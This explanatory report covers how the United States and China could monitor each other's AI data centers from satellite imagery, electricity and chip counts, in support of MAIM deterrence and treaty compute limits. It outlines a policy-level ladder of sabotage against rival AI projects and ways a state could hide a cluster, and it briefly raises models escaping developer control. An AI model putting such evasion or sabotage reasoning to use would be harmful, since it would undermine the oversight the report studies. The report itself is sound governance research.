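# Watching Rival AI Data Centers with National Intelligence before Inspections Exist

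## Why rival states would watch each other's data centers

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence want to know how much computing hardware their rivals have, where it is and what they use it for. No treaty requires states to disclose this or admit inspectors, but a government can still photograph a rival's data centers from orbit, estimate the electricity they draw and count the chips that reach them. This has become urgent because some strategists expect the United States and China to restrain each other's most ambitious AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and such threats depend on good information. Without it, a state could miss a project it wants to stop, or mistake an ordinary commercial data center for one and attack it.

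### What frontier training needs

Companies train a large AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and run models. The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) estimate that the most powerful models of that year took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train.

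Companies use many kinds of AI chip, so analysts convert them to a common measure, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware from public evidence, converts a chip to H100e by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The measure is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ from them.

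An H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at its peak, so a single chip would need some 160 years for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A hundred thousand chips could in principle finish in under a day, but clusters run well below their peak, so in practice the run would take a few days. The chips have to exchange results constantly during training, and distance slows the exchange, so the simplest arrangement is to pack them into one building or a few neighboring ones.

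Chips packed this tightly need a lot of power, and nearly all of it turns into heat that cooling equipment must remove. Epoch AI has mapped 96 large AI data centers with a combined IT power (the electricity that the computers alone can draw) of 15.1 gigawatts. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The five sites with the most power account for about a quarter of the IT power on the list. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the most computing capacity, about 1.1 million H100e.

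Cost keeps the number of builders small. *Huawei Horinger*, a data center in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e, has a capital cost of $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's page on the site. It has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chip production is even more concentrated, with one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, making almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

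Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. China's share depends on what is counted. An older Epoch AI tally, which measured the performance of chip clusters in May 2025, put it at 15 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at about an eighth of the world total, including compute that Chinese users reach remotely through cloud services.

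American analysts are looking for a fairly small stock of chips in a country that guards information closely, while Chinese analysts have to track a stock about seven times as large in a country where building permits and company disclosures reveal much of it. Both have to keep up with rapid growth. Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024.

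### Why there are no inspections yet

In arms control, formal verification means checks that states have agreed on, such as declarations, inspections and monitoring of chips. Wasil and colleagues sort checks on AI by whose consent they need. Inspectors can enter a data center, chip factory or AI company only if the suspected state lets them in. Making chips report their location or how they are used requires rules that bind the major hardware makers.

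Neither kind exists for AI, first because there is no agreement to verify. The United States and China have only begun talks. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. *Urgent* (2026), the bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, does not mention inspections. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans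 in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government has explained how that would work.

Even states acting in good faith would find it hard to set up inspections. Inspectors inside a data center might see commercial and military secrets, and states may regard their presence as a breach of sovereignty. Some of the hardware methods still need research, and nobody yet knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. States are also more likely to sign rules that they can check, but most of the checking can't start until they sign.

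Until then a state has its national technical means. The term comes from arms control and covers what a state can learn about another with its own satellites, sensors and other technical collection, without the other's permission. Wasil and colleagues use it more broadly, for any method that needs little or no access, and so they include whistleblowers and the tracking of suspicious payments. For large data centers three technical sources matter most:

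- **Satellite images** show buildings, cooling equipment and construction work, and infrared images show heat.
- **Electricity data** put a rough ceiling on the computing a site can do, though the conversion depends on which chips are inside.
- **Chip counts** combine factory output, sales and customs records to estimate how many chips a country has, wherever they are.

Spies and intercepted messages may reveal more than satellite images, electricity data or chip counts, but how well they work is secret. Outside researchers can test the other methods openly. Epoch AI's maps, which rely largely on satellite imagery and permits, show the minimum that a government with better satellites could do.

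### The MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) gives the clearest published account of a standoff that would depend on states watching each other's data centers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

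In MAIM the great powers deter one another, and the main example in "Superintelligence Strategy" is the United States and China. (For terrorists and small rogue states, the paper instead proposes denying them chips.) Each power wants to prevent a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that such a bid threatens every other state, because the winner may develop weapons that cancel their nuclear deterrents, or the builders may lose control of the system and endanger everyone.

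*Superintelligence Strategy* singles out the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, as especially dangerous. It gives the example of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a rival a few months behind might never catch up.

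The threats form a ladder:

1. Espionage against the developers' staff, devices and messages.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt training data, tamper with the model or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers, their cooling or the power plants that feed them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, which the authors think likely unnecessary.
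5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is already the default situation, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. Above-ground data centers cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. They estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the cost of the project into the hundreds of billions of dollars. In their argument, the concentration of compute makes a project both easy to spot and easy to damage.

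MAIM depends more on intelligence than MAD, the nuclear doctrine it is modeled on. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, which would be hard to miss, whereas under MAIM it acts beforehand. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes rivals disrupting a project when they come to see it as an imminent threat. The watching state therefore has to find the project while there is still time to stop it, tell a bid for superintelligence from a company that runs a popular chatbot, and judge how near the project is to success. The threat deters only if the rival believes the watching state can do all this.

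Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that states can see this much, but they discuss it only briefly. They write that one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program, is enough to spy on most AI companies, and that a giant American superintelligence project in the desert would be "easily observed by satellite". Their broadest claim is that satellite imagery can easily detect undeclared data centers, but it comes in a passage on smuggling, where officials hold license records for the chips and can send inspectors to a suspicious building. A project that a great power hides on its own soil is harder to detect, because its rival lacks complete records and cannot send inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues give no minimum facility size for either claim about satellites.

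The authors acknowledge that pictures of buildings will not settle what goes on inside them, since from above a recursion could look much like any other heavy use of chips. They want states to use the threat of sabotage as leverage for openness, so that inspections gradually replace spying, and they do not intend the standoff to last for decades. Critics doubt that it would hold even long enough for inspections to take over. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns of missed projects and false alarms. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have the same trouble.

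### Three jobs of monitoring

"Watching a rival's data centers" can mean three jobs, and evidence that is good enough for one may be nearly useless for another.

The easiest task is estimating a rival's total compute. A government can use a fairly rough estimate to judge whether the other side could be in contention at all. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales have 90 percent confidence intervals that extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Errors of that size would matter a great deal between near equals, but they do not change the conclusion when one country has seven times as much compute as another.

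To notice a sudden build-up, a state must repeatedly check known sites and chip flows. Slow construction makes this easier. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and Epoch AI's analysts have followed the site since builders began clearing the land in October 2023. A satellite that passes every few weeks will detect this kind of construction. It may detect much less if empty shells are already standing, because the analysts assume that filling a finished building with servers takes only about three months.

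Ruling out a secret project is the hardest of the three, because the watcher has to show that something does not exist. One good photograph can prove that a data center is there, but failing to find one in many places doesn't prove that it isn't somewhere else. The owner can also put the computers underground, disguise the site as some other heavy user of power, or split the chips among many small sites. Even without deliberate hiding, the public map is far from complete. Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Owners* that the sites it has located hold a minority of the world's AI compute.

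A good estimate of a country's total chips does not show whether a large data center has gone undetected. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025. Those chips may well be scattered among ordinary businesses, but the gap between the two figures is about 1.3 million H100e, more than all of Colossus 2. An analyst could know China's total to within a factor of two and still be unable to rule out an undetected cluster of that size.

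## Deciding how small a cluster must be seen

How much an undetected cluster matters depends on what its owner could do with it. Colossus 2 could in principle finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three days, while a hundred H100s would need almost 80 years. The detection threshold is the smallest cluster that a state must be able to find for its monitoring to serve its purpose, and it lies somewhere between these two.

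To set the threshold, an analyst has to decide what a dangerous project would be trying to build, estimate how much training that takes, and then work out how many chips could do it in the time available, which is the only straightforward step.

### From a training run to a cluster

The size of a run is the product of four numbers:

Training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds

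Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a cluster achieves in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and analysts often assume about 40 percent. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. (It is twice as fast in the coarser 8-bit format.) For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the calculation goes as follows:

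1. One H100 delivers 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.
2. Ten thousand of them deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
3. Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^18 gives 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.
4. With 100,000 chips, the run takes about 29 days.

The forum discussion *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* contains a similar calculation for GPT-4.5, a model from the American company OpenAI. If OpenAI trained it on 100,000 H100s for three months at 40 percent utilization, the training run used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

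A cluster's power draw can be estimated from its number of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100e with about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100e would draw about 100 megawatts. These figures leave out cooling and other overhead, which add about 30 percent at the sites on Epoch AI's map. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a cluster that uses them may draw less power for the same computing capacity.

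The technical assumptions can shift the answer, but not by much. The run on 10,000 chips takes 386 days at 30 percent utilization and 231 days at 50 percent. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut the time by up to half. The calculation is the same if the chips are spread across several sites, although training across sites adds efficiency losses.

The time allowed matters more, because a patient developer can use fewer chips for longer. One H100 running for a year at 40 percent utilization performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so 7,900 of them could complete the run in a year. Half as many would need two years, but by then the developer's methods would probably be out of date. A year is therefore a sensible outer limit for a project racing a rival, though one with no competitor could take longer.

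### What the treaty proposals would require

Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, but proposals for international agreements still have to name a figure. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory have collected these figures and found four proposals that would forbid training above a strict limit.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest limit, 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit of 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set theirs at 10^27 FLOP. The table shows the cluster that could reach each limit, using the same assumptions as before.

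| Limit on one run | Proposal | H100s needed over a year | H100s needed over 90 days | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 80 | 320 | 0.08–0.3 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 790 | 3,200 | 0.8–3 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | None (the example above) | 7,900 | 32,000 | 8–32 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 79,000 | 320,000 | 79–320 MW |

Depending on the limit, a state may have to find clusters as large as a big industrial site or as small as a room in an office building. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centers down to about 10,000 H100e. On that estimate, a state relying on its own intelligence might be able to police a limit of 10^27 FLOP, could barely police one of 10^26, and would have little hope of policing one of 10^24.

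Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deliberately chose a low limit. They reason that setting it too high could be disastrous, and that better methods will make a run of 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time any agreement takes effect. They also note that some strong models of 2025 used only slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24.

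The proposed agreement would monitor every group of more than 16 H100e, with inspectors on site at first. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22, the level above which a run would require approval. No state could find a cluster that small from outside, so the agreement does not depend on satellites for enforcement and has to combine intelligence with chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections.

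Two of the proposals also limit how fast a cluster may compute. Miotti and colleagues would forbid anything above 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre anything above 10^20, which correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The lower cap is much stricter than the limit on total training compute that accompanies it, since 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP. A cap on speed is also easier to check from outside, because satellite images and electricity data give some idea of how large a cluster is but cannot show how long it spent training one model.

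### Why the threshold falls

Any such limit goes out of date as developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. Recent evidence suggests that they had already got further than outsiders thought. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a record of the company's progress since 2023. In it, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new records for capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added on X that people often overestimate how much compute the company's models take to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

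An outside analyst would have had little chance of getting this right. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, writes that independent estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that half of the models on the chart she discusses have no estimate. With an error that large, a training run thought to need 10,000 chips might need only about 330. Anthropic had given an earlier hint when it told a writer, quoted by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic said at the time that future models would be much bigger.

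If a frontier training run needs no more than 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 H100e can complete it in ten months. A site of that size is close to the smallest that satellites find reliably. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. backslashN also notes that Anthropic's figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, so it does not leave out a large amount of compute.

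Vladimir Nesov, another user of the forum, replied that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have needed more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a larger successor might take 1.5 × 10^27. Over a year, those runs would need about 24,000 and 120,000 H100s, and clusters that size are much easier to find. These figures are one person's guesses, but the objection is sound, because a state worried about a bid for superintelligence cares about the most powerful model, which may well be the exception to "most".

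The size of a training run has also become a poorer guide to what the model can do. After pretraining, the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for doing them well. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining results than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, while o3 scored 149. An analyst who looks only for clusters that could pretrain the largest models might overlook a smaller model improved by reinforcement learning.

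California and New York laws use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, according to 机器之心. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. A training run of that size would need only about 1,000 H100s running for 290 days and one megawatt of IT power.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute required to reach a given capability would fall to about a sixth each year. They placed models and tests of different difficulty on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

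At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The cluster that could train it in 290 days would shrink from 10,000 H100e to 1,700 and then to 280, and its IT power would fall from 10 megawatts to 1.7 and then to about 0.3. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100e fit in a 12-meter container, so after two years the cluster might fit in three containers.

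A newer experiment gives a much lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the cluster of 10,000 would shrink only to 5,300 after one year and 2,800 after two.

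Part of the gap may come from the small scale of the tests. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. Experiments at 10^19 FLOP would therefore understate progress at the frontier. But a hidden project would also run at a smaller scale than the companies whose methods it copied, so it might gain less from them. The sixfold rate is thus probably too fast for a small secret cluster, while the 1.9-fold rate leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and from methods that companies keep secret.

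Data from 2026 suggest faster progress but don't yet give a better estimate of its rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years. This doesn't show that efficiency grew seven times faster, because a company can also lower its loss by training with more compute. Radar Digital also reports that progress in measured capabilities did not speed up as much.

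Even the slow rate would be a problem within a few years. A project that needs 100,000 H100e today would need only 10,000 after about 15 months of sixfold annual progress, or after about three and a half years at 1.9-fold. States would have to revise their detection threshold at least once a year.

### Whether a small cluster would matter

All of this concerns the compute needed for one finished model. Developers build data centers as large as Colossus 2 because they need compute for more than a single run. Kaplan regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though individual runs have become cheaper. According to 机器之心, this is because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

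Hendrycks and colleagues fear an intelligence recursion in which a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher at once. How many copies it can run, and how many experiments they can try, depends on its compute. On this view, a state should worry about how large a hidden project is compared with its own, and a project with a tiny share of the compute might be harmless however good its model is.

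Suppose a state devotes a million H100e to AI research and its rival hides 10,000. If research speed were proportional to compute, the hidden project would take more than eight years to match one month of the larger project's work. If speed grew only with the square root of compute, because each extra chip adds less, it would take ten months. In either case the hidden project could not win a race by its own efforts.

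Measured this way, the detection threshold rises over time. Suppose the state's own research compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for chip sales, and the state considers a hidden project dangerous once the project reaches a tenth of that compute. It would need to find clusters of 100,000 H100e today, 250,000 in a year and 625,000 in two years, so the task would get easier every year. Under the other measure, with sixfold progress, it would have to find clusters of 280 H100e in two years, less than 1/2,000 the size, and the task would soon become hopeless.

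One weakness of the argument from relative share is that a follower does not have to make every discovery itself. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, but its developers are not many years behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best model with openly published weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier on a measure of hacking ability. A secret project could likewise use published and stolen methods. It would have trouble overtaking its rival, but it could reach the same dangerous capabilities some months later.

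The choice between the two measures depends partly on what the watching state fears. The rival's share of compute is the better guide if the state fears that the rival will pull ahead and gain sole control of superintelligence. Absolute size matters if the state fears a model that can help make a biological weapon, or one that escapes its developers' control, because such a model is dangerous even if someone else has a better one.

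How small a cluster must be seen also depends on whether the large projects keep going. In an open race, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e competes with millions of chips. If both sides stop their largest projects, through a treaty or out of fear of sabotage, the hidden cluster may be the only one still advancing, and a small share of the world's chips could become most of the compute in use for frontier research. Another reply to backslashN similarly argues that under Plan A, a proposal that relies on monitoring large clusters, the pause cannot last as long if covert projects need less compute than the plan assumes. MAIM would face the same problem, because the more its threats restrain the visible projects, the smaller the clusters each side has to find.

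Better data could settle how strongly the speed of research depends on compute. Davidson calls on AI companies to publish measurements of their algorithmic progress, which would help show how much of it carries over to small clusters. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute. The most useful evidence would come from a direct test in which a team with the latest methods but only a few thousand chips tried to keep up with a leading company. If the team fell steadily behind, states could concentrate on clusters of 100,000 H100e or more as long as the race stayed open. If it kept pace, states would already need to find clusters of 10,000 H100e, and much smaller ones within a year or two.

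## Finding and measuring data centers in satellite images

A cluster of 100,000 H100e turns about 100 megawatts of electricity into heat. The machines that remove this heat usually stand outdoors, on the roof or along the walls, where satellites can photograph them. Analysts count these machines and estimate how much heat they can remove. From that, they estimate how much power the computers inside use, and then the number of chips.

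Two public sources describe the procedure in detail. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds and measures the sites on its map. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines what ordinary satellite photographs can show, using one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee. The table lists the steps. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image.

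| Step | Resolution needed | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Spot cleared land and new buildings | About 10 m | Other building projects look the same |
| Recognize halls, substations and generators | 50 cm | Warehouses, or equipment that serves a neighbor |
| Follow construction | 10 m for land and roofs, finer for foundations and steel | Weeks or months between images |
| Count cooling units and fans | 30 cm or finer | Confusing one type of cooler with another; equipment indoors |
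| Convert cooling to IT power | No image needed | Within a factor of 1.4 in 80 percent of cases |
| Convert IT power to H100e | No image needed | A factor of about 2.5 if the chips are unknown |

### Finding candidates

Analysts usually have leads before they search satellite images. Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts looked through images of much of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They zoomed in and found buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

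Finding a data center without a lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could pick out even very large data centers from images alone, because the buildings may look too ordinary. The Federation mainly studied sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and it warns that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings that lack the usual features. Koopmanschap and Barten are considerably more optimistic. They estimate that satellites reliably find clusters of 10,000 H100e, or about 10 megawatts. A government with sharper images and its own informants might manage that, but the Federation's case studies don't test whether it could.

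Software could take over some of the searching. The European Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images often enough to catch land clearing soon after it begins. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used these images to measure the plant cover that builders removed, controlling for the season so that winter changes would not be mistaken for construction. The Cipher Brief, a trade publication on intelligence, describes programs that could compare the same place across years and flag changes, such as a factory suddenly starting to give off heat.

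The Federation considers automatic detection of data centers mostly conceptual so far, partly because it would need many training images. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has tried a classifier that found every sampled site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four missed sites are too few to establish a size cutoff, and the classifier's usefulness in a search also depends on how often it raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, analysts searching a million large buildings would have to check about a thousand that weren't data centers.

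In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 1,000 data centers in China, run by over 60 operators, with a total capacity above 24 gigawatts. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its building-by-building data to investors and companies. Other published estimates of China's capacity differ from one another by a factor of 15. Most of the data centers in China probably run ordinary websites and business software, so an American analyst who has found one still has to work out whether it holds AI chips.

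### Recognizing an AI data center

A data center's main halls are usually the largest buildings on the site, with flat, pale roofs. Warehouses look similar, but they have trucks and loading bays around their edges where a data center has electrical and cooling equipment. A substation, which lowers the voltage of power from the grid, typically appears as a gray slab covered with metal frames, boxes and cables. Builders in China and in hot, dry countries such as the UAE often put it inside a rectangular building, so an analyst trained on American sites could overlook it.

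Backup generators stand in rows beside the hall and look like long, narrow boxes without fans. Gas turbines, which some sites use as their main source of power, are larger and have round exhaust stacks. Cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones. Each chiller at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 24 fans. These small fans show up clearly only in images sharper than 30 centimeters. Water-cooled chillers are generally indoors, hidden from view.

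An analyst needs several of these features together, because each can have other explanations. A substation next to a hall may supply a factory across the road, and some data centers get their power from a plant many kilometers away.

Cooling helps distinguish AI data centers from other data centers in satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expressed doubt that images could separate the two, but suggested that cooling might at least distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of Nvidia's recent chips draws over 100 kilowatts, while racks in other data centers commonly draw about 10. A building full of AI chips therefore needs far more cooling than an ordinary data center of the same size.

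Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data center buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. One of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips, so a large AI cluster can lack the most useful visible clue even when nobody has tried to hide it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

### Following construction

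Satellites are most useful during a data center's construction, because the changes are large and the roof is not yet on. The Federation divides construction into eight stages: clearing the site, laying out the halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installing the cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. An analyst who knows the current stage can estimate how many months are left. Images of the foundations may show how the builders plan to arrange the rows of racks, which could help an analyst estimate the finished hall's capacity.

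Satellite images can help check what a company says about its data centers. Khazna Data Centers announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground on the Ajman Data Center in the UAE, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports the announcement. Even with 10-meter pixels, it shows the outline of the site and a dark line inside, which a sharper image a month later showed was a road under construction.

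Satellite images contradict the next announcement. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that the builders had not finished the foundations. In images from May 28 and June 10, they were still covering the base with what looks like concrete. The steel was close to complete only around August 22, when part of the eastern end was still bare.

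Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025. It later said the first phase would end in December 2026, which fits much better with the images and the industry's usual 18 to 30 months. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Ajman is also a single, unusually well-documented site, so it doesn't show how often announcements mislead. But the same method would work on a builder with stronger reasons to lie. Errors of several months matter to a state trying to judge its warning time, the interval between detecting a dangerous project and the point when a response would be too late.

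### From cooling fans to chips

Once a site has its cooling equipment, analysts can estimate its size. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that their capacity follows closely from features visible in an image, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. It then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

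Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power capacity divided by the power capacity of its computers. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for all others.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model predicts a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from those details. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion assumes that three gallons a minute can carry away about 4.4 kilowatts of heat. The permit therefore implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts, less than 1 percent above the model's prediction.

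The agreement is usually less close. According to manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice, with predictions between 77 and 118 percent of the available reference values. It estimates that 80 percent of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But it had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so testing it on new sites would be stricter.

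Mistaking the type of cooler can cause larger errors. When the analysts treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin as evaporative cooling towers, the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The mistake was easy to notice because that was far too much for a building of that size, but an error of 50 percent might have been missed.

Colossus, xAI's earlier and smaller site in the same city as Colossus 2, is harder to measure than Omaha because it uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's estimates of its power ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published capacity is 300. The estimates were on the right scale, but an analyst with only the images could not have told which end of the range was closer to the actual capacity.

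Other evidence can narrow such a range. Epoch AI had six sources for Stargate Abilene, including direct reports of the site's power and models of its cooling and chips. Estimates from these sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147. Analysts would have fewer independent sources for a site in a secretive country, though utility and grid records may supply some.

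The last step turns power into computing capacity. Epoch AI multiplies the power each chip draws by a factor that covers the rest of the server and the network, then divides the site's IT power by the result to get the number of chips. This factor is about 1.74 for many servers. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and its chips draw 1.2 kilowatts each. It could run about 48,000 of them. If each chip has 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, as Nvidia's B200 does, the site has about 120,000 H100e.

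Since the analysts can't see the chips, they usually infer the model from the owner and the opening date. They assume that a Google site that opened in early 2026 holds the two generations of TPU that Google was receiving at the time, for instance, and that a Microsoft site from the spring of 2025 holds B200s. The choice makes a large difference, as Epoch AI's figures for five sites show:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
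|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha | Google | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle in Indiana has the most IT power on Epoch AI's map but ranks third in compute. The ratio of compute to power also changes at a single site as new chips arrive. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 1.7 times its present power and 4.5 times its present compute.

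### How much of the world's compute is on the map

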